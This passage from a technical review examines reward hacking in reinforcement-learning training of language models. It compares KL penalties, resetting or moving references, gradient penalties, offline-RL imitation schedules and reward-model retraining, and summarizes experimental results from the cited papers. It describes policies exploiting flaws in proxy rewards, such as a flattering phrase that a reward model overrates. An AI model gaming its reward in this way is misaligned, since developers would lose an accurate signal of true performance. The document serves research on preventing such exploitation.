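They then argue that changing the weights slightly makes the policy give slightly different responses. If the average reward hardly changes, the proxy reward must give similar scores to similar responses, at least around the ones that the policy usually gives.

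The last step connects similar scores to accuracy. Suppose that the true rewards of two similar responses never differ by more than $m$. If their proxy rewards differ by more than some larger amount $K$, the proxy must be wrong about that pair. Let $P$ be the probability that two responses drawn from the policy form such a pair. Then the reward model's average loss in predicting preferences exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

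$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(m)\big)^2\,P$$

With $m = 0.5$, $K = 2$ and $P = 0.1$, this is only 0.013, whereas random guessing gives a total loss of 0.69. The bound is therefore useful mainly for showing the direction of the effect.

The proof assumes that the policy chooses a continuous action with Gaussian noise, that the proxy reward is smooth, and that the true reward changes gradually between similar actions. Text doesn't fit these assumptions well, because it is discrete and has no obvious measure of similarity. For example, changing one digit can make a correct math answer wrong.

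Even if the assumptions held, the argument would show only that sharp regions contain errors, not that flat regions are accurate. A broad error, such as a bias towards length, can be smooth, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that favouring flat regions could then cause reward hacking.

The loss also compares the policy's responses only with each other. If every response contains the same flattering phrase and the reward model overrates that phrase by 2 points, the error cancels out of every comparison. The reward model could then predict preferences among the policy's responses very well even while the policy was hacking it.

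Measurements from the Pythia run with resets fit the explanation. At the start of each round, the *gradient norm* (the size of the gradient used to update the policy) rose sharply and the proxy reward climbed quickly. Once the reward had levelled off, the reward model's error on the policy's responses fell. The gradient norm fell at the same time, and so did the sharpness, which Ackermann and colleagues estimated as the largest drop in reward among 32 random changes to the weights. These quantities all changed together within one run, so the measurements don't show that flatness made the reward model more accurate.

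### Penalizing the gradient directly

If flatness is what matters, developers could aim for it without any KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested this by maximizing

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

where $J(\phi)$ is the average proxy reward of a policy with weights $\phi$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the penalty's effect, the method calculates the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it, and calculates the gradient again with the same responses. The difference shows how the gradient changes and therefore how to make it smaller. In one mathematics experiment, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is minor compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

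The results were strongest where a language model acted as judge. In the grade-school mathematics experiment described at the beginning, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9% without a penalty, but was 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. For a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the averages over three seeds were 20.7%, 24.2% and 41.0%, in the same order. The KL coefficient of 0.05 was not tuned, and a better one might narrow the gap, but the strength of the gradient penalty was not tuned either.

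In the smaller model's unpenalized run, the gradient norm began to rise when the hacking began. Developers could watch for such a rise, but Ackermann and colleagues warn that the gradient norm could be misleading if the exploit lies in a flat region.

Ackermann and colleagues also report that the gradient penalty helped when simple rules checked the answers. On a set of harder mathematics problems, unpenalized training after step 250 raised accuracy on the questions that had been easiest for the original model and lowered it on all the harder groups. With the gradient penalty, accuracy rose in all five difficulty groups. They describe the unpenalized result as a form of reward hacking, but "uneven learning" may be a better term because the correct answers to easy questions are still correct.

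### Results that do not fit

On general instructions from a dataset called AlpacaFarm, resets did not reliably beat a constant penalty. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the training comparisons and also judged how often each policy's response was better than a reference response:

| Qwen 2.5 model | No penalty (%) | Constant KL penalty (%) | KL penalty with resets (%) | Gradient penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
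| 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |

Ackermann and colleagues ran the whole process three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each time with a new supervised policy and reward model. The constant penalty scored 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, and resets scored 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4%. The averages are almost identical, at 30.4% and 30.6%. Resets scored higher only with the most accurate of the three reward models, which is discouraging because they are meant to protect against inaccurate ones.

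Early stopping and short runs may explain the difference from the summarization results. All the AlpacaFarm runs used early stopping, which would have removed any advantage from avoiding late overoptimization. The smallest and largest models trained for at most 500 steps, so with a reset every 200 steps they would have had at most two resets.

Another result from the summarization task also casts doubt on the flatness explanation. In single-seed runs comparing implementations of the gradient penalty, the best score for the smaller Pythia model was 58.4%. If this is the same kind of win rate as in the main experiment, it is lower than both the 62.2% with a constant KL penalty and the 78.1% with resets. The comparison isn't exact, because the training lengths may have differed. But if resets worked only by finding flat regions, penalizing the gradient directly should have recovered much more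 of their advantage.

With a small Qwen model, a strong gradient penalty lowered the reward model's loss below its initial level, but neither the KL penalty nor resets did. A reward model can evidently become more accurate on a policy's responses even when a better policy is available.

### Moving the reference in DPO

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) had already tested moving references in DPO and two similar methods, an approach it calls trust-region DPO. One version replaced the reference with the current policy every 512 steps. The other mixed 60% of the policy's weights into the reference at every step, so the reference stayed less than one step behind a steadily moving policy.

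Their explanation is based on the size of each DPO update, which is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta M)$, where $M$ is the policy's preference margin relative to the reference. This factor is 0.5 when $M = 0$ but only about 0.05 when $\beta M = 3$. In practice, DPO often lowers the probabilities of both responses in a pair, which causes the shift to unseen responses described earlier. Once the updates are small, training can do little to reverse this shift. Moving the reference sets $M$ back to zero and makes the updates large again. In a small artificial problem, averaged over 100 runs, ordinary DPO shifted probability to unseen sequences, while the versions with moving references reduced it.

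Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared policies at equal KL divergence. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on conversations with several values of $\beta$, and GPT-4 scored its responses to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. Close to the initial policy, fixed and moving references gave similar scores. Further away, quality fell sooner with a fixed reference, and the moving references reached a higher peak. GPT-4's scores weren't part of the training objective, so the comparison does test for overoptimization. It suggests that moving the reference improved the tradeoff between quality and KL divergence. They conclude that lowering $\beta$ alone isn't enough, but they tried only constant values of $\beta$ and left schedules to future work.

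The benefit was inconsistent across models and tasks. When the same team trained a 12-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred ordinary DPO slightly more often than either version with a moving reference. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarization experiment, moving the reference changed DPO's win rate by between −1.4 and +1.8 points across the four models. They suggest that moving the reference did not reliably help because DPO has no separate reward model whose sharp errors the policy could avoid.

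### Moving the policy back

*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023) describes a method that resets the policy and keeps the reference fixed. The method keeps a running average of the policy's weights. At regular intervals, it replaces the policy with this average and restarts the average from the initial model. Each reset moves the policy part of the way back to the initial model, whereas resetting the reference allows the policy to move further from it.

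The paper addresses reward hacking, which it groups with language drift and the loss of other abilities. It measures how much reward a method gains for a given amount of drift and reports higher reward with less drift. A drift measure can show that a policy is losing fluency or knowledge, but it is less likely to detect a fluent exploit. A good trade-off between reward and drift therefore doesn't rule out hacking.

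### References that follow the policy slowly

Some methods let the reference follow the policy as a moving average instead of resetting it all at once. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) derives equations for how such a reference behaves, which show that it restrains the policy differently from a fixed one.

Let $u$ be the change that an update would make to the weights without a penalty, and let $m$ be the share of the policy's weights mixed into the reference at each step. Let $s$ be the learning rate times $\beta$ times the curvature of the KL divergence in the direction of movement. If these quantities change slowly, the gap $d$ between the policy's weights and the reference's follows

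$$d_{t+1} = (1 - m - s)\,d_t + u$$

The gap settles at $u/(m+s)$, as long as $m + s$ is below 2. The penalty then removes $s\,d$ from each update, which leaves a steady movement of

$$u - \frac{s\,u}{m+s} \;=\; \frac{m}{m+s}\,u$$

With a fixed reference, $m$ is zero and the policy stops. With $m = 0.01$ and $s = 0.04$, it keeps moving at a fifth of its unpenalized speed for as long as the reward pushes it in the same direction. A moving reference therefore slows the policy without limiting how far it can go. If the reward model overrates some trait, a moving reference delays the damage but doesn't prevent it.

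Zhang and Ba tested a moving reference on tasks with checkable answers. When a 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions with a search engine, the moving reference raised its average accuracy from 31.2% to 34.8%. Calculating the KL divergence from the most probable tokens at each position, instead of from one sampled token, raised it further to 42.3%. The best setting mixed 1% of the policy into the reference every 10 steps. If the policy changed at a steady rate, this reference would end up about 1,000 steps behind it, so in a shorter run the reference would stay fairly close to its starting point. These results concern accuracy and learning speed, not reward hacking.

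*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) also uses a moving average as the reference, as part of a broader method that merges the weights of several policies at three stages. The method is meant to improve the trade-off between KL divergence and reward. This is close to the frontier question, but a better trade-off shows less reward hacking only if the measured reward is the true one.

Zhang and Ba included a version of this method in their search experiment, where it reached only 10.6%. They attribute this to the way it penalizes each token for the divergence of all the tokens after it, which adds a lot of noise to the training signal in long responses. The poor result therefore isn't evidence against moving averages, and it isn't evidence about hacking either.

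### Long runs with checkable answers

Ackermann and colleagues took periodic resets from ProRL, NVIDIA's recipe for very long training runs. In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving, and also cleared the optimizer's memory of past gradients. The first run became unstable towards the end, and its validation scores fell. After a reset, a second run with the same settings improved again.

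Later resets coincided with other changes, such as new training data, more responses per problem, or a longer context, so the effect of the resets alone is unclear. In the third run, the model began to repeat its answers without ending them. A reset doesn't correct a flaw in the reward, so the team changed the reward to penalize such responses. The validation scores measured performance on mathematics, programming and other automatically checked tasks, and the experiments did not compare a proxy reward with a separate true reward.

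In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether resetting the reference once, at the right time, could hold a policy at its peak. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model until its validation accuracy began to fall, then returned to the best checkpoint and made it the reference. They continued training from there with different penalty weights $\beta$. Values up to 0.1 only delayed the fall in accuracy. A value of 1.0 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving. Using the original model as the reference instead made performance deteriorate quickly.

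The KL penalty failed here partly because it hardly penalizes a policy for dropping good responses. If the policy drops half of the reference's solutions, measured by probability, and doubles the probability of the rest, the KL divergence is only 0.69 nats, which reduces the reward by 0.07 at $\beta = 0.1$. Huang and colleagues found that larger penalties sharply reduced the usual KL divergence but were much less effective at reducing the divergence in the opposite direction, which does penalize dropped responses.

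Their own method adds a correct response from the reference to every group of training responses, so the policy keeps training on solutions it might otherwise stop producing. It also optimizes a mixture of the policy and the reference instead of the policy alone. With these changes, resetting the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to higher accuracy than never resetting it.

Huang and colleagues distinguish this failure from classical reward hacking because training and validation used the same kind of answer check. The model did better on the problems it had trained on and worse on new ones, which is ordinary overfitting. The experiment still matters for schedules that stop relaxing the penalty at the best measured point. Even with the best checkpoint as the reference, a moderate penalty didn't keep the policy there, so developers would have to keep measuring true performance and be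 ready to stop.

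## What has offline reinforcement learning found about relaxing imitation?

Relaxing an imitation term often improves the true performance of simulated robots. However, many of the favourable results come from settings where new experience keeps correcting the value estimates that the policy learns to maximize. A reward model in language-model training usually isn't corrected this way, so the closest parallel is relaxing the term on a fixed dataset with frozen value estimates. In the most direct test of this, performance rose on nine datasets and fell on three.

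### A critic that the policy can exploit

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed set of records, such as logs of a robot's movements, and never gets to try an action and see what happens. Each record contains a situation $s$, the action $a$ taken there, the reward $r$ and the next situation $s'$. Most methods train a *critic*, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward after an action. Training moves each estimate towards

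$$r + \gamma\,Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\pi(s')$ is the action that the current policy would choose next. The data may contain nothing like that action, so the critic has to guess its value. Some guesses are too high, and a policy that maximizes $Q$ will seek them out. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call the underlying problem extrapolation error. It closely resembles reward hacking, with the critic as the proxy reward and the return in the real environment as the true reward.

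A critic's errors can also compound as it trains. Suppose that in every situation the policy finds an action that the critic overrates by 1 more than it overrates the actions in the data. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each update passes the error back to earlier situations, and the overestimate for the actions in the data grows towards 99. A fixed reward model's errors don't grow this way, because its score for one response doesn't depend on its scores for others or on what the policy does.

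Wu, Tucker and Nachum (*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2019) trained an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on fixed datasets for four simulated robots, and it worked for only one of them. They also found that the critic's average values were a poor guide to true performance, even when they looked reasonable. The critic's values are therefore no better for monitoring training than the proxy reward is in language-model training.

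### Behavior regularization

The standard remedy is *behavior regularization*, a penalty for leaving the *behavior policy* $\pi_b$ that produced the data. In the framework that Wu and colleagues call BRAC (behavior regularized actor critic), the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))\big] - w\,D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_b(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

Here $D$ is a measure of distance, such as KL divergence, and the weight $w$ plays the same role as $\beta$. Developers can also subtract the penalty from the critic's targets, which *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls critic penalization. Wu and colleagues found that this usually worked slightly better than penalizing the policy alone. None of the four distance measures they tried was consistently best.

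Wu and colleagues also compared fixed weights with adaptive ones. The adaptive rule came from an earlier method, BEAR, and raised $w$ whenever the distance exceeded a threshold and lowered it otherwise, much like the KL controller described earlier. At BEAR's recommended threshold, the weight kept rising throughout training because the policy almost never met the threshold. After they tuned both approaches, a fixed weight performed slightly but consistently better. This is evidence against holding the distance at a target, but it is little evidence about annealing, since the adaptive rule was not designed to loosen the penalty over time.

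Fujimoto and Gu reduced behavior regularization to one extra term. They started from TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as the force applied at a joint. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, which, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, already reduces overestimation. Their version, TD3+BC, adds *behavior cloning*, the imitation of recorded actions:

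$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\bar{Q}\big(s,\pi(s)\big) - w\,\big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, and $\bar{Q}$ is the critic's estimate divided by its average absolute value, so that the same $w$ can suit tasks with very different rewards. (The original paper puts the weight on $Q$ instead. Its default of 2.5 corresponds to $w = 0.4$.)

For a small move, if the critic's estimate rises with slope $g$ as the action moves away from the recorded one, the best move has length $g/2w$. Cutting $w$ from 0.4 to 0.08 lets the policy move five times as far. If actions lie between −1 and 1, the penalty for moving from one end of the range to the other is 1.6 times the critic's average absolute value at $w = 0.4$ and 0.32 times at $w = 0.08$.

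The imitation term in TD3+BC is stricter than the imitation losses used with language models, which barely penalize a single new exploit. Its policy chooses exactly one action in each situation, so it receives the full penalty if that action is far from the recorded one.

Fujimoto and Gu tested the method on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots. Values of $w$ between about 0.33 and 0.5 gave almost the same results, but performance dropped on some tasks when $w$ was lowered to 0.25 or raised to 1. They also found that the performance of policies trained offline kept fluctuating between evaluations near the end of training. When to stop therefore mattered, but a truly offline developer can't test policies from different stopping points.

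### Relaxing imitation on fixed data

Beeson and Montana (2022), in *Improving TD3-BC*, suggested that the right weight on imitation changes during training. A low weight at the start lets the critic's errors grow. Once the critic has learned accurate values near the data, its estimates a little further away may also be reasonable, so a lower weight could be safe. They trained TD3+BC for a million steps at $w = 0.4$. They then froze the critic, cut the weight once, usually to $w = 0.08$, and trained only the policy for another 250,000 steps.

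They used twelve D4RL datasets from three simulated robots that run, hop or walk. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data from its whole training history, and "medium-expert" data from a mixture of medium and expert policies. The table shows average scores over five seeds for some of the datasets:

| Dataset | $w = 0.4$ throughout | 0.4, then 0.08 with a frozen critic | 0.08 throughout |
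|---|---|---|---|
| Running, medium | 48.5 | 55.3 | 55.9 |
| Hopping, medium | 56.6 | 100.1 | 14.8 |
| Walking, medium | 83.3 | 89.1 | 5.0 |
| Hopping, medium-replay | 55.2 | 100.5 | 90.6 |
| Hopping, expert | 112.0 | 112.4 | 2.9 |
| Walking, expert | 110.2 | 113.0 | 4.5 |

Relaxing imitation raised the average score across the six medium and medium-replay datasets from about 62 to 80, with most of the gain coming from the two hopping datasets. Training longer at $w = 0.4$ did not produce this gain.

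The policies in the last two columns both finished at $w = 0.08$ and performed very differently, but they differed in their critics as well as their schedules. The critic trained with $w = 0.08$ from the start repeatedly learned from its own estimates for unfamiliar actions, whereas the relaxed policy's critic had learned under a strong imitation term. The schedule's entire benefit may have come from producing a better critic to optimize against. When Beeson and Montana kept training the critic after lowering $w$, scores on the walking robot's medium-expert data fell to 3.9, compared with 112.7 when they froze it.

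A cleaner test would train a new policy against the frozen critic from the first stage, with $w = 0.08$ from the beginning. If that policy did as well as the relaxed one, relaxing gradually would have made no difference to the policy. Beeson and Montana do not report such a run. In language-model training, the reward model is usually trained before the policy starts to change, so a schedule could not improve the reward model in this way.

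Relaxing imitation also lowered scores on three datasets. On the medium-expert data, reducing the imitation weight to 0.08 cut the running robot's average score from 91.5 to 63.0 and the hopping robot's from 101.6 to 69.3, with large differences between seeds. The running robot's score fell on expert data too. Smaller reductions did not help, so Beeson and Montana left the weight at 0.4 for these three datasets. They suspected that the critic could not generalize beyond the actions it was trained on.

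They discovered these failures by running the policies in the simulator, and chose the usual fivefold reduction the same way, using two of the hopping datasets. The main results therefore show what relaxation can achieve when someone can measure true performance and undo the relaxation. The results also do not include how far each policy moved from the data, so it is unclear whether relaxation raised the true return at a given distance or only helped by letting the policies move farther.

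*Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a small network to set the imitation weight for each situation, lowering it where the policy's action is close enough to the recorded one. For TD3+BC, "close enough" means within $0.1n$, where $n$ grows linearly during training. The method also imitates only the better actions in the data, because staying close to poor actions holds the policy back.

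Adding this method to TD3+BC raised the total score on the same twelve kinds of robot data from 1,001 to 1,117. Adding it to *conservative Q-learning* (CQL), which trains the critic to give lower values to actions absent from the data, raised the total from 1,030 to 1,139. The gains were largest on lower-quality data, and TD3+BC scored very slightly worse with the method than without it on two of the expert datasets. The main ablations compare state-dependent weights with a single weight and test different ways of selecting good actions. They do not isolate the effect of gradually widening the tolerance, so the improvement is only partly evidence for a schedule.

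### Relaxing imitation as new experience arrives

Many developers use offline training only as a starting point and then let the policy keep learning in its environment. Keeping the imitation term slows this later learning, but removing it at once can ruin the policy. Zhao, Boney and colleagues (2022) found in *Adaptive Behavior Cloning Regularization for Stable Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that no single imitation weight $w$ worked in every case. With $w = 0$ during online learning, a hopping robot trained offline on random data learned well, but the performance of one trained on medium or medium-expert data collapsed as soon as online learning began.

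Their solution adjusts the weight according to recent returns:

$$\Delta w = K_P\,(\bar{R} - R^*) + K_D\,\max(0,\;\bar{R} - R)$$

$R$ is the return of the latest episode, $\bar{R}$ is a moving average, and $R^*$ is a target just above expert performance. The constants $K_P$ and $K_D$ set the size of the adjustments, and the weight $w$ stays between 0 and 0.4. While the average is below the target, the first term steadily lowers the weight. The second term raises it when the latest return falls below the average. For example, suppose returns are scaled so that an expert scores 1, the target is 1.05, and the average is 0.8. The weight then rises only if the latest return is more than $0.25\,K_P/K_D$ below the average.

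This rule works because the robot's returns are true rewards. If a developer used reward-model scores instead, a successful hack would raise the measured return, and the rule would not strengthen imitation until the score reached its target. *C^2* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) used a similar rule while optimizing the bodies of legged robots, again with returns from the environment.

Beeson and Montana also tested a fixed schedule, which lowered $w$ exponentially from 0.4 to 0.2 over 245,000 online steps. Performance generally improved without severe drops, although the hopping robot trained on medium-expert data took nearly the whole run to stabilize. Luo and colleagues instead kept their weight network fixed and multiplied its outputs by a factor that declined linearly to zero. (The printed formula takes the smaller of this factor and zero, which would remove the term immediately, so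 it presumably should take the larger.) After 250,000 online steps, their version of TD3+BC scored a total of 1,219 on the twelve robot datasets, compared with 1,065 for the original method. The schedule explains only part of this difference, because their policies had also started from better offline training.

*Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that the offline constraint, which keeps the policy close to the old data, may be too conservative for fast online learning. It replaces that constraint with a limit on the policy's distance from a slowly moving copy of itself. Like the moving references in language-model training, this limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it moves in total.

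### Annealing a KL coefficient in ANCHOR

Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, tested a schedule that looks very much like the one proposed for language models. They trained policies offline with CQL and then continued online without access to the original data. The policy maximized the critic's estimate minus a KL penalty towards the frozen offline policy, with

$$\beta_t = \beta_0\,\max\!\left(1 - \frac{t}{T_{\mathrm{KL}}},\;0\right)$$

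The coefficient on the KL penalty starts at $\beta_0$ and falls linearly to zero over $T_{\mathrm{KL}}$ steps. In the main experiments, online training lasted 400,000 steps and $T_{\mathrm{KL}}$ was at most 160,000, so the penalty was absent for at least 60% of each run. ANCHOR also reduces CQL's penalty on the critic, to zero on four tasks and to a small value on the other two.

The six tasks were guiding a four-legged robot through a maze (with two datasets), doing kitchen chores with a robot arm (also with two datasets), and opening a door and turning a pen with a robotic hand. Cho and colleagues measured the success rate at the end of training and the *early drop*, the largest fall below the starting success rate during the first 100,000 steps. ANCHOR finished with an average success rate of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for the best of the other methods. Its average early drop was 0.12, and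 the next smallest was 0.24, for a method that rarely succeeded. However, Cho and colleagues picked the best of 18 combinations of settings for ANCHOR on each task and mostly used published settings for the other methods, which probably exaggerates the difference.

Annealing the KL penalty's coefficient gave the best combination of early stability and final success on three tasks, compared with keeping it constant or removing the penalty. The learning curves show that performance collapsed early on all three tasks without the penalty. A constant coefficient prevented most early collapses but limited later improvement on a maze task and a kitchen task.

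An appendix gives numbers for a similar comparison that used imitation of the offline data in place of the KL penalty. Each pair shows final success, then early drop, averaged over five seeds:

| Training | Kitchen chores (partial dataset) | Turning a pen |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation weight 1, constant | 0.96 / 0.68 | 0.97 / 0.57 |
| Imitation weight 1, annealed to 0 | 0.99 / 0.69 | 0.95 / 0.62 |
| Imitation weight 10, constant | 0.57 / 0.22 | 0.93 / 0.07 |
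| Imitation weight 10, annealed to 0 | 0.99 / 0.11 | 0.98 / 0.15 |
| ANCHOR | 1.00 / 0.06 | 1.00 / 0.14 |

Annealing made a large difference only when the initial weight was strong enough to hold the policy back. At a weight of 1, the constant and annealed runs were nearly the same, and both had large early drops. On the pen task, the strong constant weight gave the smallest early drop but slightly lower final success. A strong annealed weight sometimes did worse than a weak one. On a maze task, starting at 10 instead of 1 lowered final success from 0.94 to 0.85 and increased the early drop from 0.23 to 0.31.

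To isolate the effect of the KL penalty, Cho and colleagues also trained policies with and without it, using the same schedule for CQL's own penalty. On the other kitchen dataset, the early drop in performance was 0.57 without the KL penalty and 0.03 with it. On the door task, both drops were small (0.05 without it and 0.07 with it) because the starting policy rarely succeeded and had little performance to lose.

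There is much less evidence on how slowly to anneal. In a check with two seeds, extending the annealing from 40,000 to 160,000 steps cut the early drop on the pen task from 0.35 to 0.18 but increased it on a maze task from 0.05 to 0.12. With so few runs, neither change is reliable.

They also compared ANCHOR's fixed reference with a slowly moving one, adapted from an earlier method called PROTO. On a maze task the moving reference did about as well, finishing at 0.97 with an early drop of 0.07, against 0.96 and 0.11 for ANCHOR. On the pen task the moving reference had an early drop of 0.46, more than three times ANCHOR's. Both methods annealed the penalty, but PROTO also changes the critic's targets, so the reference policy may not explain the whole difference.

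### When annealing did not help

The benefit of anchoring depends on whether the starting policy is worth preserving. In tests on the pen task and a kitchen task, ANCHOR reduced early losses much more clearly when training started from a successful policy. On two other tasks, the offline policy almost never succeeded, so Cho and colleagues removed the anchor by setting $\beta_0$ to zero. The method remained competitive on one of these tasks, but every method failed on the other, which required a robotic hand to pick up and move an object.

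In a larger maze, they stretched the annealing over all 400,000 steps, and the policy still finished below its starting performance. Keeping both a constant KL coefficient and the full penalty on the critic gave a higher average success rate during much of the run but did not significantly improve the final result. The robot had to find a distant goal with no reward along the way, and neither approach helped it explore.

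The results also varied with the underlying algorithm. Adding an annealed KL penalty to IQL, another offline method, reduced the early drop but didn't raise final performance. For policies whose probabilities are hard to calculate, the penalty used the distance between the old and new policies' actions instead of the KL divergence. This version left final success unchanged on two tasks with one algorithm, but raised it from 0.25 to 0.92 and from 0.08 to 0.40 on two other tasks with a related algorithm.

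Several studies support a stronger or longer-lasting pull toward imitation when the starting policy is better. Beeson and Montana's relaxation failed only on datasets that contained expert behavior, and Zhao and colleagues found that a higher imitation weight was usually better when the data were narrow or the policy was already close to expert performance. Errors in the critic can do more damage to a strong policy, which also has less room to improve by moving away from the behavior it imitates.

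Cho and colleagues express this trade-off as a bound on *regret*, the policy's total shortfall from the best possible policy over the run. If the anchored phase lasts $T_1$ steps and the unanchored phase $T_2$, then under their assumptions

$$\mathrm{Regret} \;\le\; T_1\,\Delta_{\mathrm{off}} + C\sum_{t=1}^{T_1}\sqrt{\delta_t} + \mathrm{Regret}_{\mathrm{base}}(T_2)$$

$\Delta_{\mathrm{off}}$ is the starting policy's shortfall, $\delta_t$ limits the KL divergence from that policy at step $t$, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the task. The last term is the online learner's regret after the anchor is removed. Staying close to the starting policy does little harm if that policy is good, but more if it is poor, because $\Delta_{\mathrm{off}}$ is then large.

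But the bound does not show that a gradual decline is best. Its middle term is smallest when $\delta_t = 0$, so the bound is lowest if the policy doesn't move during the anchored phase and then switches abruptly to ordinary training. The bound also assumes a regret for the second phase without showing how anchoring would reduce it. The argument that anchoring helps comes from a separate lemma, which shows that the critic stays about as accurate near the starting policy, using the same kind of KL bound on error transfer as trust-region theory. Cho and colleagues describe the theory as an interpretation rather than a convergence guarantee or a derivation of the best schedule.

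### Phasing out demonstrations

Developers have long used temporary imitation to help policies that are still too weak to earn any reward. Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced *demonstration-augmented policy gradient* in 2017 to teach a simulated robot hand from human demonstrations. Their method adds an imitation term to each update and multiplies that term's weight by 0.95 after every iteration, so the weight halves about every 14 iterations. The demonstrations guide the policy early on and influence it less as it becomes able to surpass them.

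In *kickstarting*, which Schmitt and colleagues proposed in 2018, a new policy imitates a trained teacher while also learning from reward. The weight on imitation can fall during training, and a search over many parallel runs can choose its schedule by keeping the settings that lead to high game scores. The search can safely favor a lower weight because the game score is what the designers actually want to improve.

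OpenAI's *Video PreTraining* (Baker et al., 2022) is closer to language-model practice. It trained a policy to imitate people playing Minecraft, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe. A slowly decaying KL penalty towards the pretrained policy kept it from forgetting skills it would need later. Preventing forgetting is a good reason to start with a strong penalty even when the reward has no errors, so an annealed run could beat an unpenalized one without reducing hacking.

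CHORD, a 2025 method for language models, combines supervised fine-tuning on an expert's responses, weighted by $\mu$, with reinforcement learning, weighted by $1-\mu$, in one loss. The weight $\mu$ declines during training. CHORD also gives less weight to expert tokens to which the policy assigns a very high or very low probability, which limits disruption to the policy's existing skills. The main experiments measured accuracy on problems with checkable answers. They address how to learn from an expert without becoming tied to its style, and don't test whether a declining $\mu$ reduces exploitation of a flawed reward.

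### Which results apply to a frozen reward model?

The online results depend on the environment correcting the critic's errors, and a frozen reward model never gets this kind of correction. If the critic overrates an action, the policy tries it, the environment returns a lower reward than expected, and the next critic update lowers the estimate. Chen and colleagues point out that a policy trained on a static dataset cannot correct its critic this way.

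In the three-response example, the exploit makes up about 0.6% of responses at a pressure of $L = 1$, so a batch of 1,000 would contain about six. Suppose the learner uses those six to correct its estimate of the exploit's reward from 2 to the true value of −1. Raising the pressure to $L = 5$ then produces the good response 94% of the time, for an average true reward of 0.94. Without the correction, the average true reward at the same pressure is −0.19.

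A run that jumped straight to $L = 5$ would choose the exploit 58% of the time at first, but would reach the same 0.94 once it had corrected the estimate. So when the critic can be corrected, gradual pressure mainly reduces the damage during learning. This matches much of what Cho and colleagues observed. In one control run on the pen task, with neither a KL penalty nor a penalty on the critic, the success rate fell by 0.61 early on but ended at 0.89.

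ANCHOR's schedule also ends at $\beta = 0$, which would be dangerous if the reward model were frozen and flawed. PPO trains a critic alongside a language model, and new samples correct that critic too, but they make it better at predicting the reward model's scores, including the wrong ones. Retraining the reward model on new human judgements would make the two settings more similar.

It is also unclear how much of the early collapse in robot control resulted from exploiting the critic. Cho and colleagues measured how often the current critic scored the new policy's action higher while the final critic scored the original policy's action higher. That frequency should rise when a policy exploits temporary errors in the critic, but it did not consistently track the collapses. Penalizing changes to the critic did not reliably prevent them either. The anchor may be protecting useful skills from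 disruptive updates as much as it protects the policy from a bad proxy.

Beeson and Montana's experiment with a frozen critic is the better guide to language-model training because it avoids the problem of online correction. It shows that relaxing imitation to put more pressure against an imperfect, unchanging proxy can greatly increase a policy's true reward, but can also do serious harm when the proxy is unreliable just beyond the data. Beeson and Montana could tell the two cases apart only by measuring true returns.

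## Does gradual pressure help when the reward model is retrained on the way?

The case for gradual pressure is stronger when developers retrain the reward model during the run, because new labels can correct an exploit while it is still rare. Experiments show that fresh labels reduce overoptimization, but most collected them only after optimizing the policy heavily, so they don't yet show that small increases in pressure work better than large ones.

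### The loop and its cost in labels

A gradual version of the process repeats five steps:

1. Train the policy until it reaches a fixed KL divergence from its position at the start of the round.
2. Sample pairs of responses from it.
3. Ask people or a stronger model which response in each pair is better.
4. Refit the reward model to the old and new labels together.
5. Make the current policy the reference and start the next round.

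Each round produces responses slightly unlike the reward model's training data. Labeling those responses and retraining on them corrects the reward before the next increase in pressure. The same labels could also be used to decide whether to widen a trust region, by computing the ratio of the measured improvement to the improvement the reward model predicted.

The exact tilt shows how the size of each increase affects the number of labels. While an exploit with a proxy-reward advantage of $\Delta$ is still rare, an increase of $s$ in the pressure $L$ multiplies its share of responses by about $e^{s\Delta}$. The labels have a 95% chance of including the exploit at least once if they contain three examples of it on average. To reach that chance before the exploit's share exceeds $c$, each round needs about

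$$m = \frac{3\,(e^{s\Delta}-1)}{c}$$

labelled responses. The formula counts labels from all earlier rounds and allows for the worst case, in which one round just misses the exploit and its share grows by the full factor before the next.

For an exploit with $\Delta = 1$ and a reference probability of one in a million, which would reach half of all responses at $L = 13.8$, catching it below a 10% share takes:

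| Rounds | Increase in $L$ per round | Labels per round | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 2,950 | 8,900 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 270 | 1,600 |
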